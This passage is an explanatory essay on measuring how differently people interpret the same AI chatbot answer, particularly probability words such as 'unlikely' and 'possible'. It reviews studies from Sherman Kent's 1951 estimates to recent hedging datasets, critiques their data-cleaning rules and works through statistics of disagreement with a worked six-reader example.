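# Measuring how differently people read the same AI answer

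## What it means for readers to disagree about one answer

People who read the same answer from an AI chatbot can disagree about what it claims. Suppose someone asks about the side effects of a new drug and gets the reply "liver damage is possible but unlikely". Six people read only that sentence, and each writes down the chance that a patient on the drug will suffer liver damage. They write 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 percent. The person who wrote 40 understood the risk to be eight times as large as the person who wrote 5 did.

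Each of those numbers is a *reading*, or what one person takes an answer to say. A researcher can also record a reading as a range, a choice from a list or a paraphrase. *Reader disagreement* is the spread of readings across people who read the same text. Statisticians have several ways to summarize this spread in one figure, but the average doesn't measure it. The six readings average 20 percent, as they would if all six people had written 20.

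The sentence about the liver is a *risk statement*, a sentence about how likely a harm is, in words, numbers or both. A *probability word* is a word or phrase for a degree of likelihood, such as "unlikely", "probable" or "almost certain". A *hedge* is any wording that weakens a claim, such as "may", "I think" or "it appears". Some words, such as "possible", are both probability words and hedges.

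The word "possible" doesn't help readers much with the number, though. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson et al., 2025), a survey of how people and language models put uncertainty into words, cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 percent. In *The two faces of probability* (2025), the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen recalls describing to a class a lottery of 1,000 tickets with a single top prize of $1,000. Most of the students completed both "it is possible to win …" and "it is almost impossible to win …" with $1,000. Readers who want a figure from the liver sentence therefore have to rely mainly on "unlikely".

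*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) divides the communication of uncertainty into who communicates, what, in what form, to whom and to what effect. In the example, the source, content and form stay fixed, and only the reader changes.

### What reader disagreement is not

A chatbot asked the same question ten times will vary its wording and sometimes its substance. Researchers use that variation as a sign of how sure the model is. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), for instance, breaks a response into separate assertions and compares each one with further samples from the model. This measures disagreement among texts rather than among readers. Even if a model produced "possible but unlikely" all ten times, the six readers' interpretations would still range from 5 to 40.

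People who grade answers also disagree, but about quality rather than meaning. One grader may like the liver sentence for its brevity while another marks it down for giving no figure, even if both took it to mean a risk of 15 percent. The readers who took it to mean 5 percent and 40 percent could both give it four stars out of five.

Readers can agree about what an answer means even when the answer is false. Suppose clinical trials put the real rate at 2 patients in 1,000. If the chatbot had replied "20 percent of patients suffer liver damage", all six people would presumably have written 20, which is a hundred times too high. Flat falsehoods may even produce especially strong agreement, since they leave so little to interpret. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify the sources of news article snippets. ChatGPT answered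 incorrectly 67% of the time and hedged in only 7.5% of its responses.

Reader disagreement is also easy to confuse with poor *calibration*, which is a mismatch between a model's confidence and how often its claims are true. Calibration is measured over a batch of claims, not a single one. If a model puts its confidence at 90 percent on each of a hundred answers and gets 70 right, it is overconfident by 20 points, and this can be established without anyone reading the answers. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

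Calibration can also be measured for the audience. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares models' own confidence with people's estimates of whether the models' answers were right. The people's estimates tracked accuracy less well, and on multiple-choice questions the main reason was that they trusted the answers too much. But readers can all trust an answer too much to the same degree, so poor calibration doesn't imply disagreement. Disagreement does matter to calibration when a model expresses its confidence in words, because checking calibration then requires a number for each word, and readers may choose different numbers. Suppose a model gives a hundred warnings that a harm is "unlikely", and the harm occurs in twenty of those cases. The warnings are perfectly calibrated for a reader who takes the word to mean 20 percent, but they badly understate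 the danger for one who takes it to mean 5 percent.

In measurement theory, *reliability* is the consistency of results across raters or occasions, and *validity* is whether the results reflect what one set out to measure. If three nurses use the same faulty thermometer on a patient and all write down 39 degrees when the true temperature is 37, their measurements are reliable but invalid. In everyday speech, "reliable" means something closer to "trustworthy", so the two senses are easy to confuse.

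One might want readings to match either the probability the writer had in mind or the real rate of liver damage. Close agreement among readers does not guarantee either match. Whether agreement should still count in an answer's favour is a separate question.

### The number, the event and the action

The six readers disagree about a number, but people can also agree on the number and disagree about what it refers to. *Why do single event probabilities confuse patients?* (Gigerenzer and Galesic, 2012) describes a psychiatrist who warned patients that the antidepressant fluoxetine carried a "30-50% chance of developing a sexual problem". The psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one. Many of the patients thought something would go wrong in 30 to 50 percent of their own sexual encounters.

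Gigerenzer and Galesic then asked 190 adults in Berlin what the phrase meant. Among those aged 18 to 35, 78% of the people who were better with numbers and 65% of the rest chose the intended meaning. Among those aged 60 to 77, the shares were 38% and 33%, and another third of that older group chose encounters. All 190 saw the same percentages, so a researcher who had asked only "what percentage?" would have recorded no disagreement.

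People also read weather forecasts differently. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast means. About two thirds of New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' definition, that it rains on 30 percent of days like tomorrow. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30 percent of the time. A reader of the liver answer could conceivably similarly take "20 percent" to mean a fifth of the liver instead of a fifth of the patients.

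Lastly, readers can differ in what they do. Two people may both understand that a drug carries a 15 percent risk of a particular harm, but one takes the drug and the other, who has had liver trouble before, refuses it. Rewording the answer would not remove that difference, and neither reader has obviously misunderstood the answer.

Wording can also change what people do, even when they take it to mean the same probability. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) describes an experiment about a patient considering a new migraine treatment. Nearly all participants who were told there was "some possibility" that it would help would have advised her to try it, but only a third of those told that this was "quite uncertain" recommended it. Yet people took both phrases to mean roughly 30 to 35 percent. Participants who were given only a numerical probability split 58% to 42% in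 favour, so the phrases swayed people more clearly than the number did, one towards the treatment and the other against it.

Readers can differ a lot in one of these three ways and only a little in another. In the rain study, people who understood the forecast very differently made similar decisions. Those who held the meteorologists' definition would take an umbrella on a short errand at a 56 percent chance of rain, on average, and those who thought the forecast was about the share of the region would take one at 51 percent. Differences over the number affect a decision only when readers' numbers fall on either side of the point where the decision changes. If everyone would refuse the drug at a risk above 25 percent, four of the six readers would take it and two would refuse. If the cut-off were 50 percent, all six would take it.

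### Sherman Kent and the first surveys

The worry that readers will understand the same words differently is much older than chatbots. In March 1951, American intelligence officials issued an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked one of the officials, Sherman Kent, what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was jolted because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

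Kent then asked fellow members of the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. Kent, who tells the story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), found this misunderstanding among the people who wrote the sentence more disturbing than the readers' confusion.

Kent's remedy was a chart that assigned odds to five phrases, from "almost certain" at 93 percent down to "almost certainly not" at 7. It put "probably not", and its accepted synonym "unlikely", at 30 percent, give or take 10. By that standard, three of the six readers of the liver answer read it too low, at 5, 10 and 15 percent. Colleagues whom Kent called the "poets" resisted the chart, and Kent gave up on getting it into the back of every estimate. Kent also noted in a footnote that a phrase conveys more than a number,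 since calling an important danger with a 30 percent chance "improbable" would probably sound much more dismissive than the writer intended.

Kent gave an anecdote about one phrase, and the next article in the same journal gave survey results for many. For David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* (1964), 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers gave odds for such phrases on a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The analysts' list had 41 expressions. Wark spoke of a consensus when at least 70% of respondents came within 10 points of the most common answer. "Unlikely" met that standard, since its most common value was 20 and 80% of analysts answered between 10 and 30. "Possibly" did not, because only 53% of analysts came within 10 points of its most common value, 50. For "serious possibility" the figure was 49%, and the analysts' answers had two separate peaks.

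Only four of the six imaginary readers fall between 10 and 30, so they are somewhat more scattered than Wark's analysts. That seems about right for the general public, since the analysts shared a profession and in many cases an office. Wark conceded that the survey was informal and that colleagues could have compared answers.

Researchers usually trace work on the public's vocabulary for probability to *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities* (Lichtenstein and Newman, 1967). Lichtenstein and Newman collected numerical estimates from 188 people for 41 words and phrases, and found the responses reasonably consistent. They also found that opposite phrases were not symmetrical around 0.5. "Quite likely" averaged 0.79, so symmetry would put "quite unlikely" at 0.21, but it averaged 0.11.

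Those averages are still in use. Ulmer and colleagues list the 1967 study among the sources researchers use to assign numbers to a language model's words, and *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines the study's mean of 0.72 for "likely" with later results in a table that has one probability per phrase. Such a table is convenient, but it leaves out how much readers differ. Teigen's 2022 review of such studies finds that groups generally agree but individuals differ widely, more than most people seem to be aware of. Phrases like Kent's are still read in different ways. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, reports on an online quiz with more than 5,000 participants, in which answers varied most for "realistic possibility", a phrase the British government officially defines as a 40 to 50 percent chance.

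### One wording, very many readers

Kent wrote for a small circle of officials, who could ask in conversation what the words meant. A chatbot's wording reaches many more people. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had nearly a billion weekly users in mid-2026. Axios, in *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), reported from OpenAI's figures that more than 40 million people a day use it for health information.

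Suppose one in a thousand of those 40 million people, or 40,000 in a day, gets an answer that describes some side effect as "unlikely". If they divide as the six readers do, about 13,000 will take the word to mean a risk of 30 percent or more, and nearly 7,000 will take it to mean 5 percent. Their answers won't be identical, but the word will appear in much the same kind of sentence. Doctors each phrase things differently, and a doctor who sees that a patient is alarmed can stop and explain. If a widely used model habitually writes "unlikely", all of its users are exposed to the same wording.

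A user who reads "unlikely" in an answer can ask how unlikely, and may well get a figure. But they have no reason to ask if they assume everyone reads the word the same way.

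## Collecting readings from people

To find out how differently people read "unlikely", a researcher has to show them the word and ask what they take it to mean. The researcher must choose a text, a question, a way of responding and a group of readers, and then decide whose responses to exclude. Each of these decisions can change how much disagreement the researcher finds.

### The text

The simplest text to show people is a phrase with no sentence around it. For *CAPphrase*, the public dataset from the online quiz, Kucharski collected a number from 0 to 100 for each of 19 probability phrases shown this way. This makes the phrases easy to compare, but each reader has to imagine a context, and someone thinking of rain may give "unlikely" a higher number than someone thinking of plane crashes.

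A full sentence gives everyone the same context, but their readings then also depend on what they already know about the subject. A reader who has heard bad things about a drug may assign a higher probability to liver damage when reading "liver damage is unlikely" than they would assign to the word "unlikely" alone.

A whole answer is closest to what chatbot users see, but it is also the hardest to ask about. Suppose the answer says that liver damage is unlikely, that headaches are common, and that the user should see a doctor if their skin turns yellow. If the researcher asks how confident the answer sounds overall, two readers may give different numbers because they were thinking of different sentences.

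### Whose probability?

A pharmacist reads a chatbot's answer that says "liver damage is unlikely". They think the chatbot means about a 20 percent chance, but they know the drug and put the real risk at 1 percent. They will write 20 if a researcher asks "how likely does the speaker think it is?" and 1 if the researcher asks "how likely do you think it is?"

Only the 20 is a reading of the answer. The 1 is the pharmacist's own estimate, which also depends on what they know and how far they trust chatbots. Ulmer and colleagues warn against equating comprehension with belief, since people also weigh how reliable the source seems and how plausible the content is. A study that asks readers for their own estimates can therefore find disagreement among people who understood the text the same way. It can also miss disagreement, because two pharmacists who read "unlikely" as 5 and 40 percent might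 both ignore the chatbot and write 1.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) has data on both questions. Its 210 participants read the record of a puzzle game up to the point where one player replied to an instruction to place a piece. They rated how confident the reply seemed and how likely it was to be correct, both from 0 to 100. Generic replies averaged 85.5 for confidence and 77.6 for correctness. More detailed replies averaged 85.7 and 67.3, so they seemed about as confident but less likely to be correct. With the puzzle board in view, the averages were 83.3 and 53.7. For hedged replies, the averages were 58.5 and 56.1, close enough that a researcher who had tested only those replies might have concluded that the two questions were interchangeable.

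Asking how confident a text sounds is slightly different from asking what probability the speaker has in mind. For example, "I am certain that liver damage is unlikely" sounds very confident but describes a small risk.

Teigen and other psychologists have also run the task in reverse. They show people a range of outcomes with the frequency of each, and ask them to complete a sentence such as "it is unlikely that …" with a value. People who translate "unlikely" into a number usually say 10 to 40 percent. In the reversed task, they often pick a value above the highest one shown, which had never occurred. So how people interpret a word may be a poor guide to how they would use it.

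### Ways to respond

Here is how one imaginary reader might respond to "liver damage is possible but unlikely" in six formats.

| Format | Response | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 20 percent | Hides how vague the word is to the reader |
| Range | 5 to 40 percent, best guess 20 | Doesn't show how well the values in between fit |
| Membership function | A curve that peaks near 20 percent and fades out by 50 | Takes dozens of judgments |
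| Ranking | Less likely than "possible", more likely than "very unlikely" | Gives an order but no sizes |
| Paraphrase | "Maybe one patient in five gets liver damage" | Hard to compare across readers |
| Choice | Looks it up before taking the drug | Mixes the reading with the reader's caution |

Most studies ask for a number because it is quick to give and easy to analyse, but it is less exact than it looks. Ulmer and colleagues note that people treat multiples of five as round numbers and use them as approximations, so a reader who writes 20 and one who writes 25 may not disagree. Many studies accept only multiples of five, which is a problem for rare harms because a reader who thinks "very unlikely" means 1 percent has to choose between 0 and 5.

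Asking for a range as well as a best guess lets the researcher see differences that a single number would miss. Two readers may both give 20 as their best guess, while one would accept anything from 15 to 25 and the other anything from 5 to 60. The researcher can also spot people whose best guess lies outside their own range, without comparing them to anyone else. However, readers may interpret the limits differently. Some will include every value the word could possibly cover, and others only the plausible ones.

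Rankings suit people who are uncomfortable with percentages. Kucharski's quiz included questions such as "Which conveys a higher probability: Likely or Probable?" But someone who reads "unlikely" as 5 percent and "possible" as 20 will rank them the same way as someone who reads them as 40 and 60. Kucharski therefore asked the same people for both comparisons and numbers, in randomised order, and published more than 150,000 judgments.

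A free paraphrase can expose a misunderstanding that the researcher never thought to ask about, as when patients applied the psychiatrist's "30-50% chance" to their own sexual encounters. But to measure agreement between paraphrases, the researcher needs a distance function, a rule that assigns a number to how different two responses are. "One patient in five" and "20 percent of people who take it" are far apart if the rule counts shared words, but nearly identical if it compares meaning. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) lists the method of measurement among the sources of measured disagreement, along with random noise and confusing instructions.

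Converting readings from one format to another is risky. The table of probabilities in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* averages mean estimates, midpoints of ranges, and ratings on a 1-to-7 scale that were rescaled to 0–1. For "likely", the midpoint from one study was 0.70, reassuringly close to Lichtenstein and Newman's mean of 0.72. The rescaled ratings are more doubtful. Each step on the seven-point scale becomes almost 17 percentage points, so a rating of 6 is counted as 83 percent even though the people who chose it never gave a percentage.

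### Drawing a curve for one reader

A *membership function* is a curve showing how well one person thinks a word fits each probability from 0 to 1. Its height is 1 where the word definitely applies and 0 where it definitely doesn't. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, obtained such curves without asking anyone for a number. They displayed probabilities as areas on spinners, like the ones in board games, and asked people how much better a word described one spinner than another. The curves also predicted the same people's judgments of which of two words better described a spinner.

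*Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases* (Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox, 1987) compared this procedure with a simpler one. After a practice session, twenty graduate students each judged five phrases in two sessions. A computer drew spinners that were part red and part yellow, and the students imagined a pointer that could land on either colour. For "unlikely", the yellow part covered 5, 14, 23, 32, 41 or 50 percent of the spinner.

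In the direct version, the students saw one phrase and one spinner, and moved an arrow along a line to show how well the phrase described the chance of landing on yellow. In the comparison version, they saw two spinners and moved the arrow towards the one the phrase described better. The surer they were, the further they moved it. Six spinners make 15 pairs, so five phrases took 75 judgments.

To turn comparisons into a curve, let *R* be the position of the arrow, from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the left spinner fits far better and 0.5 is a tie. The left spinner's margin over the right one is then 2*R* − 1.

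Take just three spinners, at 5, 23 and 41 percent. Suppose that for "unlikely" a student prefers 23 to 5 with *R* = 0.8, 23 to 41 with *R* = 0.9, and 5 to 41 with *R* = 0.6. The margins are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2. Each spinner's score is its average margin, counting a zero for the comparison with itself:

- 5 percent: (−0.6 + 0.2 + 0) / 3 = −0.13
- 23 percent: (0.6 + 0.8 + 0) / 3 = 0.47
- 41 percent: (−0.8 − 0.2 + 0) / 3 = −0.33

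If the researcher rescales the scores so that the best spinner gets 1 and the worst gets 0, the curve has heights of 0.25, 1 and 0. In this small version, the 0 means only that the 41 percent spinner fitted worst of the three.

Each student's results were consistent across the two sessions, with an average correlation of 0.86 for either method, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the students differed a great deal from one another, most strikingly over "possible". Of the 40 curves for that word (one per student and method), 22 had a single peak, 6 rose all the way, 3 fell all the way, and 9 had no sensible shape. Some students thought "possible" fitted better the more yellow a spinner had, while others thought it fitted best somewhere in the middle. Asking students only for a number could easily have missed this difference.

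Rapoport and colleagues consider it meaningless to average different people's curves. A rising curve and a falling one could average to a flat line, which would imply that the word fits every probability equally well, though neither person believes that.

The results also depended on the method, even though the same people judged the same phrases. In 52 of 100 cases, direct ratings produced a higher curve than pair comparisons, which makes the word look vaguer. The reverse happened in about a dozen. Pair comparisons matched a separate ranking task slightly better, so they may be more accurate, but they are probably too slow to use for every sentence of a chatbot's answer.

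### Relying on Marvin

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked people what they would do, rather than what they thought the words meant. Participants imagined a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. They saw a question about the capital of a country, chosen so that they probably wouldn't know the answer, and the start of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's …", with the name of the city left out. They then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. Twenty-five people each answered 106 such questions.

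The 25 participants mostly agreed at the extremes. Everyone relied on "I know it's", and nobody relied on "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's". They split on phrases in the middle, with 44% relying on "I think it's" and 52% on "I'm pretty sure it's". Near-synonyms could have quite different effects. For example, 68% relied on "it is likely it's" but only 24% on "it is probable it's", a difference of 11 people. Small gaps between phrases mean little, because each person accounts for four percentage points.

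The task also works for statements with no hedge. One can ask people whether they would rely on "It's Nouakchott", though it would be odd to ask what percentage it stands for. People relied on plain statements of this kind 86% of the time.

The task can't distinguish differences in how people read a phrase from differences in how cautious they are. Looking things up carried no penalty in this version, which probably encouraged caution. A researcher who wants to separate the two also has to ask people to give their reading as a number.

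In further experiments with new participants, Zhou and colleagues gave a point for relying on a correct answer, deducted one for relying on a wrong answer, and gave nothing for looking the answer up. They removed the lowest-scoring 20 percent of participants to exclude spammers. In the best-calibrated version, Marvin's confident phrases always came with right answers and its hedges with wrong ones. Phrases were classed as confident or hedging based on how people had responded in the first experiment. Someone who honestly understood the phrases in an unusual way could therefore have scored badly and been mistaken for a spammer.

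### 94 readers and 14 expressions

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) compared how people and language models read 14 expressions, from "almost certain" to "highly unlikely". They wrote 60 statements that no reader could check, 15 each about future events, half-known facts, possessions and preferences. A typical item might state that Olga believes it is unlikely that her boss owns a blue car. Participants then gave the probability, from Olga's perspective, that her boss owns one, in steps of 5 from 0 to 100.

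The design isolates the words well. Participants know nothing about Olga's boss, so they have little reason to replace Olga's opinion with their own. A second experiment used trivia statements to test how much people's own beliefs interfere. The two practice examples contained "impossible" and "certain", which presumably showed participants what the ends of the scale meant without hinting at the middle.

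Each participant answered 28 items, two for each expression. The 94 participants gave 188 readings per expression, enough to show the shape of the distribution. Belem and colleagues use these distributions to score a response by how common it is among people, a measure they call proportional agreement.

They recruited 100 people in the United States whose first language was English. They lost one set of responses to a technical problem and removed five more people whose ordering of the expressions differed too much from the group's. The cut-off was a rank correlation of 0.2, where 1 is an identical order and 0 is no relationship.

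This rule keeps unusual readers in the data. Someone who gives 40 to "unlikely", 70 to "likely" and 95 to "almost certain" has the same order as someone who gives 5, 55 and 80, so both stay. The rule mainly removes people who click at random. It will miss a careless reader who gets the order about right, but that seems acceptable in a study of disagreement.

Sixty statements and 14 expressions make 840 different sentences, and the participants gave 2,632 answers, or about three per sentence. The 188 readings of "unlikely" are therefore readings of different sentences, and some of their spread may come from the statements rather than the readers. Belem and colleagues expected this effect to be small because the statements are so neutral. That is plausible for statements about blue cars and yoga studios, but it would be a bad assumption for statements about side effects.

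### 10,000 sentences and five readers each

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected 50,000 ratings of a varied set of sentences. They gave four language models 200 factual questions with the answers, and had each model write ten sentences per question at each of five levels of confidence, from high confidence down to a refusal to answer. They sampled 10,000 of the resulting 40,000 sentences. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated how confident each sentence sounded from 0 to 100, ignoring whether it was true, with five workers per sentence.

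The dataset covers far more of the ways a chatbot might hedge than a list of 14 expressions can, but five readers are too few to show how a whole population reads any one sentence. If one person in ten reads a phrase very differently from everyone else, the chance that five random readers include no such person is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. With 94 readers, the chance of including none is about 1 in 20,000.

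The instructions probably reduced disagreement as well. They included four rated examples, and in one of them a sentence beginning "I believe" had a score of 60. Workers who would otherwise have given such sentences 40 or 80 knew from this example what the researchers expected.

Tao and colleagues then cleaned the ratings. Each survey of 105 sentences contained five that experts had already rated. They rejected a worker's whole survey if the worker strayed too far from the experts on at least three of those five. The 50,000 ratings are those that passed. Some of the remaining workers had still ignored instructions, for example by rating refusals such as "I'm sorry, but I can't definitively answer that" 100 instead of the required 0. Tao and colleagues called workers "responsible" if they consistently gave refusals a 0. For each of the five confidence levels, they calculated the mean of the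 responsible workers' ratings and the standard deviation, a measure of how far ratings typically lie from the mean. They then deleted every rating, from any worker, that was more than one standard deviation from the mean for its level.

That left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings. Tao and colleagues kept only the 1,622 of 10,000 sentences that still had at least three ratings, and used each sentence's average rating as its score.

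The worry about careless workers was justified. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 68 percent of them lie within one standard deviation of the mean, so workers who resembled the responsible ones would have lost about a third of their ratings, but the actual loss was three quarters. The refusals are even stronger evidence. Only 11 of roughly 2,000 survived, which honest disagreement can hardly explain, because the instructions had stated the correct rating.

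But the rule also removes honest disagreement. The six readings of the liver sentence are 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 percent, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of about 12. The rule therefore keeps only readings between 8 and 32, and drops the 5 and the 40 even if the people who gave them read carefully. Dropping them barely changes the mean, which goes from 20 to just under 19, but it reduces the standard deviation from about 12 to about 7.

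The rule can remove ratings even when workers agree, because its limits are set for each intended confidence level rather than for each sentence. If a sentence was meant to sound highly confident and all five workers independently rated it 55, the rule could remove all five ratings. This may partly explain why 988 of the surviving sentences come from the moderate level and only 64 from the high one.

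A cleaned average may be good enough for Tao and colleagues' purpose, which was to test how well different methods convert hedges into confidence scores. They concede that it is not ideal, since one person could reasonably give "I believe the answer is apple" 30 percent and another 70. But their procedure would very likely remove at least one of those ratings. Because of this filtering, the narrow spread in the six sample sentences they print, where the five ratings never differ by more than 20 points, is not evidence that people mostly agree about hedges. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has since supplied the human ratings to language models as a guide for rating hedges.

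### Careless readers and unusual ones

A careless reader and a careful one with an unusual interpretation can both write 40 when most people write 15. To tell them apart, a researcher needs evidence other than how far their numbers are from everyone else's.

The most direct way to check whether a number reflects how someone reads a sentence is to ask again. If a person who wrote 40 for the liver sentence sees it twenty minutes later, mixed in with other items, and writes 38, that is probably how they read it. If they write 85, the 40 was weak evidence of their reading. The spinner studies are persuasive because the large differences Wallsten and colleagues found between people were stable.

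*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used repeats in a related task, in which people rated the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale. When annotators saw a pair again in reversed order, their new rating was always within one point of the old one. When two different annotators rated similarity of meaning, their ratings were within one point of each other 81.5% of the time. This gap looks like honest disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha for meaning was only 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, but comparing that figure with the repeat ratings exaggerates the gap because alpha doesn't use the same one-point standard.

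Attention checks work best when they leave nothing to interpret. That study included pairs of identical responses, which any attentive person should rate as identical. A reading study might similarly include the statement "the chance of liver damage is exactly 20 percent". The expert-rated items in Tao and colleagues' survey were less suitable because some were hedges. A worker who gives 99 to "I guess the answer is …" is almost certainly not paying attention, but in less extreme cases the check partly tests whether the worker reads hedges as the experts do. Tao and colleagues sensibly set a lenient standard, and 90 percent of workers passed.

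Researchers can also ask people to explain their judgments. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another in 500 cases, chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. They wrote down their reasons and later reviewed them. In 188 of the cases, annotators decided during the review that some labels were mistakes. Some disagreement remained, so the labels had contained both errors and real differences, which researchers could not have distinguished using the labels alone.

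These checks require a record of who gave which rating. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), much of the apparent disagreement was associated with a single annotator, who had supplied a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items. Dropping that annotator would have changed the agreement figures. But the gaps might have reflected which items the annotator chose to label as well as how few they labelled, and the data were insufficient to separate the two. The paper therefore does not present the filtered figures as corrected ones.

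With repeated ratings and worker identities, Tao and colleagues could have screened people instead of ratings, removing workers who contradicted themselves or failed unambiguous checks and keeping every rating from the rest, including the extreme ones. The dataset might still have been much smaller than 50,000 ratings, but they would have learned something from its spread about how people read.

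## Turning readings into a measure of disagreement

The six readings of the liver sentence, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 percent, can be treated as readings of the word "unlikely". Suppose the same six people, in the same order, read "possible" as 5, 10, 40, 45, 50 and 60 percent. They seem to disagree more about "possible", but how much more depends on the statistic, and for some decisions they are no more divided over "possible" than over "unlikely".

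### Distance from the middle

The standard deviation measures how far readings typically lie from their mean. If *n* people give readings *x*₁ to *x*ₙ with mean *m*, then

standard deviation = √[ Σ(*x*ᵢ − *m*)² / (*n* − 1) ]

The mean for "unlikely" is 20, so the six readers are 15, 10, 5, 0, 10 and 20 points away from it. The squares of those distances add up to 850. Dividing by 5 gives a variance of 170, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 13.0. For "possible" the mean is 35, the squares add up to 2,500 and the standard deviation is 22.4.

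Dividing by 6 instead of 5 would give 11.9 for "unlikely", which is the "about 12" in the example of Tao and colleagues' cleaning rule. Dividing by 6 is fine for describing these six people, but *n* − 1 is better for estimating the spread in a wider population, because the readings in a sample lie closer to their own mean than to the population's. With a hundred readers, the two methods give nearly the same result.

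The formula squares each distance, so one extreme reader can dominate the result. If the person who read "unlikely" as 40 had written 90, the standard deviation would have risen from 13 to 31.

The interquartile range avoids this problem. It is the distance between the lower quartile, which a quarter of readings fall below, and the upper quartile, which a quarter lie above:

interquartile range = upper quartile − lower quartile

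With six readings, one can take the range from the middle value of the lower three to the middle value of the upper three. This range is 20 for "unlikely" (10 to 30) and 40 for "possible" (10 to 50). Changing the highest reading of "unlikely" from 40 to 90 doesn't affect it. But this can also mislead, since nearly a quarter of readers could take "unlikely" to mean "almost certain" without changing the range. In small samples, the range also depends on the software. A common rule that interpolates between readings gives 16 and 31 instead of 20 and 40.

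Belem and colleagues used the interquartile range to compare people with language models. The range averaged 15 points for people and about 1 point for GPT-4 across their 14 expressions. GPT-4 gave nearly the same number for an expression whatever sentence it appeared in.

### Two readers at random

Most people have no feel for a standard deviation. It is easier to imagine giving the same answer to two people and asking how far apart their numbers will be. The average over all pairs is the mean difference:

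mean difference = Σ|*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / number of pairs

Six readers make 15 pairs. For "unlikely" the differences add up to 240, so two readers differ by 16 points on average. For "possible" they add up to 400, or 26.7 points per pair.

The standard deviation can also be calculated from the differences between pairs of readers. *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021), an article about a software package for measuring agreement, gives an identity that removes the mean from the formula. This implies that the variance is half the average squared difference between two different readers. For "unlikely", the average squared difference is 340, so the variance is 170, as before.

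An average can't distinguish many small differences from a few large ones, so a researcher may prefer the chance that two readers differ by more than some set amount *d*:

chance of a large difference = pairs with |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| > *d* / number of pairs

With *d* at 20 points, this is 4/15 for "unlikely" and 8/15 for "possible". The result is sensitive to the exact cut-off because people answer in round numbers. Two pairs of "unlikely" readers differ by exactly 20 points, so counting differences of at least 20 would raise the figure for "unlikely" to 6/15. A researcher should therefore choose *d* before seeing the data, ideally at a size that matters in practice.

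Often what matters is a decision, such as refusing the drug at a risk above 25 percent. *Threshold disagreement* is the chance that two readers fall on opposite sides of that line. If *k* of the *n* readers are above it,

threshold disagreement = 2*k*(*n* − *k*) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Two of the six people read "unlikely" as more than 25 percent and four read "possible" as more than 25 percent, while the rest read each word as less. Each word therefore divides 2 × 4 = 8 of the 15 pairs of readers at this threshold, even though one word's standard deviation is much larger than the other's. At other thresholds, either word can divide more pairs.

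| Decision changes at | "Unlikely" | "Possible" |
|---|---|---|
| 17 percent | 9/15 | 8/15 |
| 25 percent | 8/15 | 8/15 |
| 35 percent | 5/15 | 8/15 |
| 55 percent | 0 | 5/15 |

With the threshold at 17 percent, "unlikely" divides people more than "possible" does, because the threshold falls in the middle of their readings of "unlikely". Readings of "possible" are more spread out, but the extra spread comes mostly from people who read it as far above 17 percent and would refuse the drug anyway.

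In a large population where a share *p* of readers is above the line, the formula becomes 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. The six readers' 8/15 exceeds one half only because the sample is small.

Threshold disagreement is the most practical of these measures, but it needs a threshold, and readers don't all share one. It also ignores how far apart readings are. With a threshold of 25, it counts readings of 24 and 26 as complete disagreement and readings of 26 and 90 as none.

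### When the mean describes nobody

The six readings of "possible" average 35 percent, but nobody gave a number within four points of that. Two people thought the word meant a 5 or 10 percent chance, and four thought it meant roughly an even chance. A writer who saw only the mean would conclude that readers take "possible" to mean about one in three.

Adding a measure of spread doesn't necessarily reveal the two camps. Six other people could have written 5, 17, 29, 41, 53 and 65, which are evenly spaced and form no camps. Their readings would have the same mean, 35, and the same standard deviation, 22.4. The mean difference would be 28 points instead of 26.7, and the threshold disagreement at 25 percent would again be 8/15.

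If a term has two senses, readers may be quite sure of what it means and still interpret it very differently. This matters for terms such as "serious possibility" in Wark's survey and "possible" in Rapoport and colleagues' experiment. The simplest remedy is to plot the readings.

### Readings that match exactly

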